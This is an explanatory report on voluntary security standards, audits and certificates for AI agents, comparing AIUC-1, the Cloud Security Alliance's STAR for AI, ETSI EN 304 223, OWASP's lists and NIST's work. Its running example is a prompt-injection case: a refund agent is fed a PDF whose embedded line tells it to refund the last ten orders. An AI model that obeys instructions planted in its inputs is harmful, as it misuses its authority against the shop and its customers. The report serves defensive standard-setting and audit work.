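# Voluntary security standards and audits for AI agents: how they are written, how compliance is checked, and what a certificate proves

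## What an agent security standard is and who publishes one

A security standard for AI agents is a document that sets out what a company should do to prevent attackers or errors from causing its agents to harm the company or its customers. An AI agent is software built on an AI model that pursues a given goal by choosing and carrying out actions, usually through tools. Most of these standards date from 2025 and 2026. Their publishers include a European standards organisation, a US government agency, two non-profit security associations and a private firm that also insures agents. Compliance is voluntary. For some of the documents, an auditor can examine a product or a company, which may lead to a certificate. The others have no one to check compliance, but people call them standards too.

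### A refund agent and an attack on it

An online shop might put an agent on its help page. When a customer writes that a parcel never arrived, the language model inside the agent reads the message, looks up the order and issues a refund if the shop's policy allows it. A model only produces text, so it issues the refund by writing a structured request, known as a tool call, that names a function (such as "issue refund"), an order number and an amount. Ordinary software around the model then runs the function. The agentic system consists of the model, its instructions, the refund function, the order database, the agent's permissions, any step where an employee has to approve, and the servers underneath.

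Now a fraudster sends the shop a PDF delivery receipt containing a line that tells the agent to refund the last ten orders without further questions. The model receives the shop's instructions, the customer's message and the receipt as one continuous text, and it cannot reliably tell which words carry the shop's authority. If it follows the line in the receipt, the fraudster has carried out a prompt injection, an attack in which text placed in an agent's input makes the agent follow the attacker's instructions. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard, lists indirect prompt injection and the poisoning of training data among the risks that set AI apart from traditional software.

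A firewall audit would not catch the fraudulent refund. The auditor would check which machines can reach the payment service, over what kind of connection and with which credentials. The refund request would pass, because it comes from the right server with valid credentials and is encrypted and correctly formatted. The failure was in the agent's decision to pay, which depended on text the attacker wrote. The network audit still matters, since a thief who steals the payment credentials doesn't need prompt injection, but it doesn't cover what the agent can do with the access it is supposed to have.

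*Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* uses the same risk as a worked example. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a US firm, sent this response in July 2026 to the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that monitors the financial system. AIUC publishes a standard for agents called AIUC-1 and included the standard's requirements and controls with the response. A requirement is a numbered statement of what a company must achieve, for instance that the agent's tool calls stay within its authority. A control is a specific safeguard that helps to meet a requirement. For the refund agent, AIUC names a list of approved tools with a check on each call, a limit on the rate or value of transactions, a record of every call and, optionally, human approval for sensitive actions.

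Evidence is anything an auditor accepts as showing that a control exists or works. The shop might provide the configuration file that lists the permitted tools and a month of tool-call records. AIUC adds a test in which an outside assessor tries to get the agent to take unauthorised actions, access restricted data and make decisions outside its remit.

Auditors distinguish a control's design effectiveness, which is whether it would reduce the risk if it ran as described, from its operating effectiveness, which is whether it ran that way over a stated period. For example, a $50 refund cap can be well designed but fail in operation because an engineer switched it off for a busy weekend, and nobody would learn that from reading the policy.

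The auditor's conclusions apply only to the agent's operating envelope at the time, meaning the tasks, users, tools, data, limits and approvals within which it worked. If the refund agent is later given a second tool that changes customers' bank details, the old conclusions may no longer apply. AIUC calls this kind of alteration a material change.

### Guidance, risk lists, catalogues and certificates

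Guidance is advice that readers may follow or ignore. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), for example, says on the page for its planned AI security controls that organisations may use "as many – or as few" of the suggestions as apply to them.

A risk list names what can go wrong. The best known for agents is the Top 10 for Agentic Applications from OWASP, a non-profit community that has published such lists for web software for two decades. OWASP GenAI Security Project (2025) released it in December 2025 with input from more than 100 contributors and a review board that included people from NIST, the European Commission and the Alan Turing Institute. Its entries include hijacked agent behaviour, tool misuse, and abuse of identity and privilege. The fraudster's PDF involves at least the first two. The list includes mitigations, and *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*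 describes it as "a clear starting point". It has no pass mark, so a buyer learns very little from a vendor's claim to be "OWASP Top 10 compliant".

A control catalogue goes further and breaks the work into items that somebody can check one by one. One example is OWASP's *Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS)*. Version 1.0 has 191 requirements in twelve chapters, including one on agents and the software that coordinates them and another on the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect models to tools. Each requirement belongs to one of three levels, from a baseline for every AI system up to defences for critical infrastructure. In a typical item, the checker verifies that agent identity credentials "rotate on a defined schedule", a yes-or-no question for the refund agent. OWASP says that AISVS does not cover governance or risk management and points readers elsewhere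 for both.

One of the standards it points to is ISO/IEC 42001, which the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published in December 2023. This management-system standard covers how an organisation governs its use of AI, including who is responsible for what, how the organisation assesses risks and how it corrects mistakes. An auditor who certifies the shop against it has checked whether the shop runs such a process, so the shop could deserve its certificate and still have an agent that pays the fraudster.

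A product certification applies to a defined product. AIUC-1 is one, since AIUC applies it to identified agentic systems and combines evidence about controls with technical tests of the agent. AIUC warned the FSB against treating certification and assurance as the same thing. As AIUC uses the terms, a certificate shows that specified criteria were met, while assurance about a deployment requires an independent party to judge whether the controls suit that particular use and work there.

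### Who does the checking

In a self-assessment, the company reports on itself. An attestation is an auditor's signed opinion on the company's claims about its controls. Certification is a third party's statement that a defined subject meets the criteria of a standard. Accreditation is formal recognition that an auditor or certification body is competent and impartial.

Agent security standards are modeled on two older schemes. One is SOC 2, which comes from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. An accounting firm examines a service provider's security controls and, if the provider chooses, its controls for matters such as availability and privacy, then signs an opinion. A Type 1 report covers how the controls are designed at one date, while a Type 2 report covers how they operated over a period, often six or twelve months, and lists the auditor's tests and any exceptions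 found. The reports are long, and customers usually read them under a confidentiality agreement.

ISO/IEC 27001 is the management-system standard for information security. ISO writes the standard but does not certify companies. A certification body audits the company and issues a certificate with a statement of scope. An accreditation body, in most countries a national one, checks the certification body. AIUC uses "accredited" differently, to mean auditors accredited for AIUC-1 in particular.

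AIUC-1 borrows from each of these models. Outside auditors review evidence about controls, as they do for SOC 2, and the process ends in a certificate, as it does under ISO/IEC 27001. AIUC adds regularly scheduled attacks on the agent. According to a press release by the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a non-profit association, certification involves an annual review of operational, legal and technical controls and quarterly red-teaming, meaning deliberate attempts to make the agent break its rules.

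### The instruments in late 2026

The Cloud Security Alliance runs the programme with the most levels. Its AI Controls Matrix (AICM) is a catalogue of controls, and providers of AI services use its STAR for AI scheme to show how they meet them, with the results listed in a public registry. The Alliance's *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI* sets out two levels. At Level 1, the provider fills in a questionnaire, the AI-CAIQ, on how its service implements the AICM controls. It can also have software validate the answers to earn a badge called "Valid-AI-ted". No third party audits anything at this level, but the Alliance says the automated route also earns a "Level 1 certification", so a buyer who sees "certification" in a sales deck has to ask which level it refers to.

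Level 2 adds an independent assessment and builds on audits a provider may already have. A provider can extend an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate to AI security through the AICM, without needing ISO/IEC 42001. It can also start from ISO/IEC 42001, because that certificate shows that a management system exists and the AICM adds security controls an assessor can examine. A third option is to extend a SOC 2 engagement, which gives customers the AI findings in a report format they know. In each case, the assessment covers the provider's AI service and the controls around it. The Alliance's description of the levels includes no step in which someone attacks an agent, which is roughly the gap that AIUC-1 fills.

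ETSI, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute, wrote EN 304 223 for AI systems in general. It has thirteen principles in five phases, from secure design to end of life. None is specific to agents, but several provisions fit the refund case well. Developers and operators shall grant an AI system only the permissions on other systems that it needs to function, and shall assess the risk of granting them. Operators shall log what the system and its users do. In the standard, "shall" marks a condition of conformity and "should" a recommendation. ETSI requires security testing before release and before deployment but only recommends *independent* testers, so a company can conform fully even if its own staff test its agent. ETSI acknowledges that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems after all the controls are in place. A companion document, TS 104 216, covers how to assess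 conformity.

EN 304 223 began as a technical specification in April 2025. National standards organisations then approved it by vote, as SecurityWorldMarket's *ETSI releases global EN standard for securing AI* reported, and ETSI adopted it on 8 December 2025. The national organisations had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it and to withdraw any conflicting standards of their own. In Estonia it took effect on 31 December 2025, according to the national catalogue's entry for EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025).

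On 2 September 2026 the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) announced a new edition of its older Top 10 for applications built on language models, which it had checked against thousands of real incidents. According to Michael Bargury of the security vendor Zenity, "excessive agency" now ranks third and is the risk on which expert opinion and the incident record agree most clearly. In the refund case, an agent would have excessive agency if it were authorized to refund ten orders when its job never requires more than one. The project also took over a donated Agent Control Standard, which covers enforcement while an agent is running, and published a crosswalk, a table that matches its guidance to other frameworks' requirements.

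NIST does not certify agents and has not yet published a finished agent standard. It launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* lists three tasks for the initiative: to help industry develop agent standards and keep the United States in the lead in international standards bodies, to support open-source protocols, and to research agent security and identity. Under the first task, industry is to write the standards, while NIST produces what its *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) calls "voluntary guidelines".

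Identity has received the most visible attention. A concept paper of February 2026 drew more than 600 responses, and on 27 October Booth (2026) and colleagues at NIST and the research organisation MITRE set out ten tenets in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises them. Every agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, because when agents share or borrow credentials, nobody can tell afterwards what acted and for whom. Access should be minimal, temporary and revocable. The rules on what an agent is permitted to do should stay separate from what the agent decides to try.

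That last tenet applies to the fraudster's PDF. Security engineers call the refund agent a confused deputy because it holds real authority and an outsider steers how it uses that authority. The tenets combine several measures against this, including deterministic access decisions. At the shop, a program with a fixed rule and no language model would compare each refund request with the limit and refuse the excess, whatever the PDF contained. NIST concedes that current technology does not fully meet every tenet.

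NIST is also preparing control overlays, which its *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* defines as fully specified sets of controls and guidance that result from tailoring a baseline. For each one, NIST works out which controls in SP 800-53, its large general catalogue of security controls, matter for one kind of system and how to apply them. The use cases include single agents and groups of agents. The first draft of any overlay was due early in the US fiscal year 2026, around the end of 2025. By January 2026, NIST's *COSAiS Predictive AI annotated outline* (2026) scheduled drafts of the first two volumes by June, placed the agent volume last of five, and set 2027 for the final versions of the whole series.

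Two further NIST efforts are at the stage of drafts and plans. A draft taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, which NIST (2026) released on 9 November with a focus on agentic systems, is open for comment until 18 December. NIST also plans voluntary principles for incidents in which highly capable agents act outside their intended task during training and evaluation, as reported in MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. (Readers who look these documents up will find "super intelligence" or "SI" where they expect "AI". A September 2026 executive order imposed the term on federal agencies.)

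| Instrument | Publisher and type of body | Subject of the check | Who checks | Status at latest date found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIUC-1 | AIUC, private company | An identified agentic system | Outside auditors review controls; AIUC runs the technical tests and issues the certificate | Text of the 15 July 2026 release is public |
| AI Controls Matrix and STAR for AI | Cloud Security Alliance, non-profit association | A provider's AI service | Level 1: the provider, with optional automated validation. Level 2: an independent assessor | Open for listings; link with AIUC-1 since 30 June 2026 |
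| ISO/IEC 42001 | ISO and IEC, international standards bodies | An organisation's management of AI | Certification bodies | In force since December 2023 |
| EN 304 223 | ETSI, European standards organisation | AI models and systems, agents included only by implication | The company or an assessor of its choice; TS 104 216 gives the method | Adopted 8 December 2025; national deadline 30 September 2026 |
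| Top 10 for Agentic Applications | OWASP GenAI Security Project, open community | Nothing; it is a risk list | Nobody | Released December 2025 |
| AISVS | OWASP, open community | An AI application, requirement by requirement | Developers, testers or auditors who choose to use it | Version 1.0 is stable; 1.01 in progress |
| AI Agent Standards Initiative | NIST, US government agency | Nothing yet | Nobody | Identity tenets 27 October 2026; draft attack taxonomy 9 November 2026 |
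| Control overlays for AI systems | NIST, US government agency | An organisation's use of AI, with agents as two of the cases | The organisation itself | Agent volume planned; series due to be final in 2027 |

AIUC-1 is the only entry in the table that certifies a particular agent and has someone attack that agent as part of the process. The entries also share contributors and sources. The Cloud Security Alliance and MITRE are among the technical contributors to AIUC-1, and ETSI cites OWASP, NIST and MITRE as references for its principles. When two of these documents call for the same control, their agreement is therefore weaker confirmation than if they had been written independently.

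### What "voluntary" means in practice

Companies in Estonia are not legally required to follow EN 304 223. The Estonian catalogue entry lists "None" in the field for the directives or regulations behind the standard. ETSI's many "shall" requirements bind a company only once it claims to conform. The September deadline applied only to national standards bodies, which had to publish the text.

Vendors also face commercial pressure to follow these standards. The Cloud Security Alliance encourages purchasing departments to use STAR for AI when selecting and approving vendors, and OWASP suggests that buyers cite individual AISVS requirements when they evaluate suppliers. A small company that sells refund agents to banks may find that every bank wants a certificate even though the law does not require one. ETSI's standard, EN 304 223, requires developers and operators that use an outside provider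 to carry out due diligence, and recommends that they ensure the provider follows the standard too. A large firm that adopts it can therefore pass it down to suppliers that never chose it.

Registries give companies another reason to get certified. Since the announcement of 30 June 2026, a company with a STAR listing and an AIUC-1 certificate can display an AIUC-1 "trustmark" on that listing. The Alliance presents this as an easier way for buyers to judge a provider's agents. Its announcement mentions no further examination by the Alliance, so the mark adds no information beyond the AIUC-1 certificate. It does show the certificate where procurement staff already look, and they can also notice when a listing lacks the mark.

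An insurer could require a certificate as a condition of cover or use it to set the premium. AIUC is well placed to do this because it both certifies and insures agents, though that dual role raises questions about its independence. It is unclear whether insurers actually require certificates. The Alliance's announcement mentions AIUC's insurance business but describes no policy that depends on holding AIUC-1.

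Regulators can press firms to follow a voluntary standard without passing a law, by describing good practice. The FSB's June 2026 consultation on AI in finance discussed certifications and outside attestations among the ways to manage risk from suppliers. AIUC, which disclosed its commercial interest in outside assurance, asked the FSB not to prescribe a particular framework and argued that certificates should "inform, and never substitute for, institutional and supervisory judgment". It also proposed wording under which a provider's certificate does not by itself show that the bank buying an agent has properly configured and controlled it for a given use. On that view, a bank that demands a certificate from the maker of a refund agent still has to check which tools it has connected to the agent, what limit it has set and who approves large refunds.

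## Choosing the controls that go into a standard

A certificate for the refund agent covers only the controls that the drafters chose to put in the standard. If they don't mention a cap on refunds, the auditor has no reason to look for one, and a bank that buys the agent can't tell from the certificate whether refunds are capped.

### From a threat to a control that someone can check

Drafters start with a list of threats. AIUC's refund example for the FSB starts with an agent that attempts an unauthorised refund or calls the wrong payment tool. Drafters can borrow threats from OWASP's list or NIST's taxonomy of attacks, but lists that predate agents miss much of what matters. The usual reason, given by the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, is that older AI systems produced an output for a person to act on, whereas an agent decides, uses tools and chains actions, often with no human review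 at any step. Lists also go out of date. AIUC-1's July 2026 text still cites NIST's 2023 taxonomy as a model for adversarial testing, although NIST issued a newer edition in March 2025.

AIUC leaves part of the list to the vendor. Under requirement C001, the vendor writes its own risk taxonomy, based on what its system can do and where it runs. C005 then requires safeguards against the agent-specific risks in that taxonomy, and C012 requires outside testing for them. This makes sense for a standard that has to fit both refund agents and coding agents. But if a vendor overlooks a risk or deliberately leaves it out, C005 and C012 don't require a safeguard or a test for it.

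Next, the drafters turn each threat into an objective, the outcome they want. In the refund case, AIUC wants the agent to use only approved tools and to stay within the powers and spending limits for its identity and job. The matching requirement is D003, "Restrict unsafe tool calls", which has five controls.

The drafters then have to decide how specific to be. One of the five controls limits the rate of tool use and transactions, but AIUC gives no figure for it. A $50 cap would make no sense for an agent that pays suppliers, so the shop picks the number, and even a $50,000 cap would meet the wording. An auditor who judges design effectiveness could object to that cap, but would be relying on their own judgement.

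Each control also needs evidence that an auditor can examine. In its auditing guidelines for application providers, the Cloud Security Alliance gives auditors steps for checking every control specification in its matrix. Under independent assessment, for example, the auditor verifies that significant changes or emerging risks trigger a new or updated assessment. Writing the check alongside the control also helps drafters notice when they can't name a record or test that would show the control working, in which case it is probably only an aspiration.

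Finally, they mark each item as mandatory or optional and match the list to other standards. The Australian Government labels every criterion in its own AI standard this way, so readers can see which ones a compliant agency may have skipped. For example, evaluating existing reference architectures (outline designs for a system) is "Required", while monitoring new ones is "Recommended".

### Who decides

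AIUC decides what goes into AIUC-1, with a good deal of outside advice. Sensiba, which is provisionally accredited to audit against the standard and so has an interest in its success, names MITRE, the Cloud Security Alliance and Stanford's trustworthy AI lab as co-developers, and says the consortium behind the standard includes more than 250 security leaders. Heads of security at large companies mostly buy agents, so AIUC probably hears customers' views. But AIUC's filing with the FSB mentions no vote for the consortium, no public comment period and no right of appeal.

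In exchange, AIUC can change the standard quickly. It merged two requirements into others in one quarterly update in early 2026. But AIUC also earns money from certificates, which could tempt it to make the requirements too easy to meet. Its insurance business gives it some reason to keep them strict, since weak controls in the agents it insures would lead to claims it has to pay.

The Cloud Security Alliance and OWASP work through open groups that publish drafts and take comments from anyone. They take between a few months and about two years to produce a new catalogue. The balance of interests depends on who takes part, and security vendors can more easily pay staff to do so than small businesses can. Project leaders settle disagreements, and contributors usually have no way to appeal.

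ISO and IEC have the most formal process. National standards bodies comment and vote on a draft, which passes if at least two-thirds of the votes from participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. A national body that thinks the committee broke the rules can appeal. The process commonly takes about three years, which is long given how quickly agents change. ETSI turned its April 2025 specification into a European standard in only eight months, including the vote, but it started from a finished text. Formal rules also don't guarantee balanced representation, because national delegations consist of people whose employers let them attend.

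Lenny Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive who has written about certifications since the predecessor of SOC 2, expects the market to do part of what a formal process would. He thinks a new certification needs several rounds to settle, as auditors compete, vendors gain experience and buyers ask sharper questions, and that AIUC-1 has only just begun. That's plausible for controls that buyers know to ask about. Market pressure helps less with controls that few buyers have heard of, including several of the important ones for agents.

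### What AIUC-1 contains

The July 2026 text has 51 active requirements in six domains: eight on data and privacy (A), ten on security (B), twelve on safety (C), four on reliability (D), fifteen on accountability (E) and two on misuse that could harm society (F). The security domain has about a fifth of the requirements, although some in other domains also bear on security, such as D003 on tool calls, under reliability, and A003 on data access, under privacy. Many of the others concern harmful or false statements, paperwork and plans for when things go wrong.

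AIUC lists the controls under each requirement as "shoulds" or "mays", with 118 "shoulds" and 66 "mays" by a count of the text. It keeps the binding labels, "mandatory" and "supplemental", in its online registry. AIUC's response to the FSB calls three controls supplemental, and all three are "mays", so "should" seems to correspond to "mandatory" and "may" to "supplemental". The following six requirements show how AIUC divides controls between the two categories.

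| Requirement | "Shoulds" | "Mays" |
|---|---|---|
| A003, limit the agent's data access | Limit access to data the task needs | Give each agent a unique, verifiable identity; grant permissions for one subtask at a time |
| A004, protect trade secrets | Give users guidance on what not to enter | Detect proprietary information in outputs; monitor high-risk cases |
| B006, prevent unauthorised actions | Restrict the agent to approved services; alert on violations | Run the agent's code in a sandbox; check each tool call against a policy before it runs |
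| D003, restrict unsafe tool calls | Allow only approved tools; check parameters; cap use; log calls | Require human approval for sensitive operations; review patterns of use |
| E015, log activity | Log inputs, steps and outputs; store the logs with access controls | Record the full chain of tool calls, delegations and approvals; make logs tamper-evident |
| F001, prevent cyber misuse | Provide the model developer's test results | Detect and block malicious requests |

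A004 is the oddest of these because it requires safeguards that prevent the AI system from leaking confidential information, yet the only measure it lists as a "should" is guidance for users. If the refund agent can read the shop's supplier contracts, guidance for staff would not stop a customer from persuading it to recite one.

Whole requirements can be optional too. In its response, AIUC describes four as optional: C007 on flagging high-risk outputs for human review, C009 on real-time feedback and intervention, E013 on quality management, and E017 on transparency documents. It also uses the words "when selected" for C008, on monitoring risk categories. An optional requirement can also contain optional controls. A vendor may choose C007 and still have no reviewers, because setting up the review workflow is a supplemental control.

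### What the optional controls would have stopped

In the refund case, the fraudster's PDF contains an instruction to refund the last ten orders. A vendor that has implemented only the "shoulds" in D003 has approved the refund tool, because the agent needs it. The requests pass the software's parameter check because each one names a real order and an amount no larger than its price. The cap might stop the sequence, depending on where the vendor set it. If it allows twenty refunds an hour, all ten go through and are fully logged.

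The controls marked "may" would work better here. A policy check before each call could use ordinary code to refuse any refund for an order that doesn't belong to the customer in the conversation. A rule that sends the third refund in one conversation to an employee would also stop the attack early. A sandbox, a closed environment with limited access to files, networks and credentials, would help little, since the fraudster needs only the refund tool. But for an agent that writes and runs code, a sandbox could be the most important control on the list.

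That difference is the best argument for AIUC's approach. If sandboxing were mandatory for everyone, the refund vendor would pay for a control it hardly needs. Requiring human approval of every refund would remove most of the reason to have the agent. One of the examples under A003 is connecting the agent to the identity systems of large enterprises, which gains little for a small vendor with one agent on one server. The division between the columns is also less strict than it looks, because a careful vendor could put the customer-matching rule into the parameter check that D003 already lists as a "should".

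But a careless vendor could leave it out and still hold the same AIUC-1 certificate. AIUC's recommendations to the FSB are stricter in places. It proposed that every in-scope agent at a financial institution have "a unique, attributable identity", and that staff be able to pause the system or revoke its permissions, with a test to show that this works. None of the "shoulds" in A003 covers identity, and C009, which includes a way for users to pause or stop the system, is optional. AIUC was consistent on human approval, since it offered the FSB value limits and automated monitoring as alternatives. A bank that follows these recommendations can't rely on the certificate as evidence that an agent meets them.

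A better standard would make a control mandatory under a stated condition. AIUC already decides which requirements apply based on a system's capabilities, architecture and deployment. The same method could require sandboxing for any agent that runs code and a policy check for any agent that moves money. This would add work for the drafters, but it would keep costs down for the vendor of a refund agent without certifying a coding agent that has no sandbox.

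### Agent identity

Other controls depend on identity. AIUC's objective for the refund case, for example, refers to limits assigned to the agent's identity. If the shop also runs a stock agent, and both agents log in to the payment service with the same account, the service can't apply a different limit to each. Its log shows only the account, so an investigator can't tell which agent paid the fraudster, and disabling the account stops both agents.

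The optional measures under A003 (the "mays") describe a remedy. Each agent gets a cryptographic key and signs its requests, and the payment service checks the signature before acting. The agent connects to the customer's identity system through OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the common protocols for letting software act on a user's behalf. It publishes a card that lists its tools and permissions. It receives permissions only for its current subtask, and a sub-agent doesn't automatically inherit the permissions of the agent that launched it.

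B008 comes closest among the "shoulds". It covers authenticating callers at the system's interfaces, for example with scoped tokens and mutual authentication between agents. Authentication establishes that the caller holds a valid credential, so two agents that share a credential will both pass.

AIUC might hesitate to go further because NIST itself concedes that current technology falls short of some of the identity tenets from NIST and MITRE. One problem is that OAuth permissions tend to be broad. A token that allows "issue refunds" normally allows any refund, whichever customer asked. Delegation can also go unrecorded. If the refund agent hands a job and its token to a second agent, the payment service receives a valid token and may have no record of the handover. Extensions to OAuth can record who is acting for whom, but every service along the chain has to support them.

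A standard that required one technical solution now could tie vendors to a method that the field abandons in a year. Giving each agent a separate account needs no new technology, so AIUC could make that a "should" and leave the cryptography optional until the standards settle. Even a perfect way to identify agents would not have stopped the fraudster, because the refund agent would have signed all ten requests with its own key.

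### Crosswalks

A company that already holds an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate doesn't want to prove twice that it reviews access rights. A crosswalk, which matches the requirements of one standard to those of another, lets the company reuse its evidence. Publishers like crosswalks because a new standard looks like less extra work when much of it matches what customers already do.

A simple crosswalk puts two requirement numbers in the same row without showing how the requirements relate. NIST's internal report 8477 describes a more careful method that uses ideas from set theory. One requirement can equal another, be a subset or superset of it, partly overlap with it, or have no relationship to it. If requirement X is a subset of requirement Y, a company that meets Y has also met X, but a company that meets X may have met only part of Y.

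The Secure Controls Framework, a large catalogue of controls, uses this method to map its controls to the EU's AI Act, but the entries need careful reading. Its *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM) EU AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)* (2025) lists the Act's Article 3, which contains legal definitions, as a subset of a control on standardising a company's technology and process terminology. A company could satisfy that control with a consistent glossary that defines "AI system" more narrowly than the law does. The 2025 edition has an optional column for the strength of each relationship. The 2026 edition, *NIST IR 8477-Based Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM)*, also records the rationale for each entry, such as "functional", meaning that the mappers compared what the two items achieve and not just their wording.

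Even correctly matched controls can differ in strength. ETSI accepts security tests by a company's own staff, while AIUC-1's D004 calls for outside experts to test tool calls at least every three months. A crosswalk could fairly list both under "security testing", and a vendor whose own staff tested the agent once before release would then seem to cover most of D004. The word "should" can also mislead, because ETSI uses it for recommendations and AIUC-1 uses it for the stronger of its two groups of controls.

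AIUC's response to the FSB includes a crosswalk from the FSB's twelve sound practices to AIUC-1. The row on human oversight lists detection and review of high-risk outputs under C007, intervention under C009, two workflows for human review, human approval for sensitive tools, and records of what the agent executed. C007 and C009 are optional. AIUC calls the review workflows supplemental and, elsewhere in the response, says the same of human approval. The execution records correspond to a "may" under E015. So a vendor could apparently be certified without any of the controls in that row. AIUC labels several of them as optional and calls the whole mapping illustrative, but crosswalks tend to be reduced to a grid of ticks in sales decks, where readers can easily miss which controls are optional.

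A crosswalk would be safer to use if each row also showed whether the item is mandatory in both standards, who checks it and how often. Few crosswalks have room for that, so a buyer has to consult both standards for the rows that matter most. For an agent that moves money, those are the rows on tool calls, approval and identity.

### When a company follows the list perfectly

All of this assumes that the controls on the list are good ones. *Compliance Cautions* (Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues, 2020) tested that assumption on three older American standards, none of which concerns AI: the tax authority's rules for protecting federal tax information (IRS Publication 1075), the payment card industry's PCI DSS, and CIP 007-6, an electric grid standard from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC). The researchers asked what could still go wrong if an organisation did exactly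 what each standard said and nothing more.

Six researchers with an average of 14 years in digital security reviewed the standards, and at least three of them read each one line by line. They logged problems independently and kept only the 148 that everyone agreed on. They rated the risk of each problem by estimating how likely it was to cause harm and how severe the harm would be.

| Standard | Controls | Problems | Extremely high risk | High | Moderate | Low |
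|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRS Publication 1075 | 309 | 81 | 2 | 13 | 32 | 34 |
| PCI DSS 3.2 | 851 | 46 | 0 | 8 | 22 | 16 |
| NERC CIP 007-6 | 79 | 21 | 1 | 4 | 6 | 10 |

About a fifth of the problems were high or extremely high risk. Stevens and colleagues rated the grid standard as the strongest of the three, and it did have the fewest problems in total. But it had roughly one problem for every four controls, which was no better than the tax rules, and PCI DSS had a much lower rate.

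Just over half of the 148 issues were what the researchers call under-defined processes, where the standard specifies a task but omits a detail that security depends on. PCI DSS required penetration tests but set no deadline for fixing the flaws they uncovered and didn't specify who must fix them. An assessor told the researchers that companies often put off the repairs until the month or so before an inspection. The grid standard required user authentication only "where technically feasible", so old equipment with no passwords could stay in place and count as compliant.

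Making a control optional can also discourage companies from adopting it. In two places, PCI DSS had the assessor run extra checks only if the company had installed a particular control, such as automated monitoring, so a company without the control could not fail those checks. Stevens and colleagues rated the harm as low, but AIUC-1's supplemental controls could create the same incentive, because a vendor has to produce evidence of human approval only if it selects that control. The researchers recommend making important controls mandatory and moving optional advice to a separate document. AIUC prints mandatory and optional controls under the same requirement.

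However, some of the evidence favours AIUC's flexible wording. The tax rules forced organisations to make users change passwords regularly, which encourages people to write them down. Some organisations would have been better off if they had been free to choose. PCI DSS restricted access to card data by "CGI scripts", an old kind of web program, but did not mention newer software that can do the same thing. A detailed mandatory control can do harm once technology changes, and agent technology is changing faster than payment systems did.

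The researchers then gave 49 of the problems, mostly the riskier ones, to four compliance experts, who confirmed 36, called 10 plausible and rejected 3. Experts confirmed 35 of the 40 problems in the tax rules and PCI DSS. The grid expert, who had helped write NERC's standards, confirmed only one of nine and called seven plausible, partly because other documents in the same series fill some of the gaps. This limits the method, since few organisations follow only one document. *Above and Beyond* (Stevens, Kokulu and colleagues, 2022) followed up by studying organisations that add their own measures where they see gaps in a mandatory standard. Still, all four experts in the first study had seen auditors use these documents as line-by-line checklists, and the grid expert had audited facilities that did only what was written.

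AIUC-1 avoids some of these faults and shares others. It calls for outside tests every quarter but lets the vendor set the deadline for fixing the findings. It also calls for "appropriate retention periods" for logs without specifying their length. The tax rules called for a review after any "significant change" but never defined one, so a reviewer could call every change insignificant. AIUC-1 is more specific. Under E004, the changes that need approval include a different model, a material edit to the agent's main instructions, and the addition or removal of guardrails, and AIUC suggests a 10% shift in test performance as a threshold. The Cloud Security Alliance's implementation guidelines call for assessments at least once a year and after "significant changes", so a company would do well to agree with its auditor in advance on what counts.

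Stevens and colleagues also tried to report their findings, but none of the three standards had a channel for reporting flaws. The group working on PCI DSS responded best. Its draft of version 4 had already fixed one problem by extending the rules from the part of the network that holds card data to the whole network, and it was considering the researchers' comments on ambiguous wording. The grid expert promised to raise the findings in future working groups, though the next revision was years away. The researchers contacted the IRS nine times over three months and received only automated replies. The US agencies and contractors that track software vulnerabilities declined to list the problems because they were in standards rather than software.

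NIST offered to take the findings into account in later revisions. Nearly half of the problems in the tax rules were in a section that the IRS had copied from old versions of NIST's general catalogue, SP 800-53. NIST had since updated the catalogue twice, but the IRS was still auditing organisations against the old text. This is the most useful lesson from the case for anyone who drafts agent standards from existing catalogues.

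## Issuing new versions of a standard

The IRS was still auditing organisations against text that NIST had replaced twice. If the IRS had stated which edition its rules were copied from and set a date for adopting the next one, everyone could at least have seen how old the text was. Agent standards go out of date faster, so AIUC issues a new release of AIUC-1 every three months. The drawback is that two companies can hold the same certificate for meeting different requirements.

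### What a version policy has to settle

Suppose an auditor examined the shop's refund agent in March 2026. In September, a bank asks whether anyone checked how the agent stores its payment credentials. The answer depends on which version of the standard the auditor used, and AIUC published two more versions between the audit and the bank's question.

A fixed release schedule lets vendors and auditors plan for changes. Stable numbering lets readers follow old audit reports and crosswalks, because D003, for example, means tool calls in every release. If the publisher drops an item, it should never reuse the number. When ISO and IEC revised ISO/IEC 27001 in 2022, they renumbered all the controls and cut the total from 114 to 93, mostly by merging old controls, though they also added eleven new ones. Companies had to redo every spreadsheet that cited the old numbers, and the lower total made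 it look as if the revision had reduced the work.

Vendors also need a public log of what changed and when, and a transition period in which to adapt. The payment card industry published version 4.0 of PCI DSS in March 2022, let companies use the previous version until March 2024, and made most of the new requirements binding only in March 2025.

The hardest question is what happens to existing certificates. The publisher can tie each certificate permanently to the version the auditor used, which makes the certificate easy to interpret but means it becomes outdated. Or the publisher can require holders to meet each new version by a deadline, which keeps certificates current only if somebody checks the new requirements between audits.

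### AIUC-1's releases in 2026

The January release clarified existing requirements and added controls specific to voice agents, according to Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026), a guide from a vendor of AI security testing. One result remains in the July text under E016, which calls for telling callers that they are talking to an AI, for example with an audio notice at the start of the call. The release also added labels for categories of evidence and a questionnaire for setting an audit's scope, according to an unsigned wiki page, *AIUC-1*.

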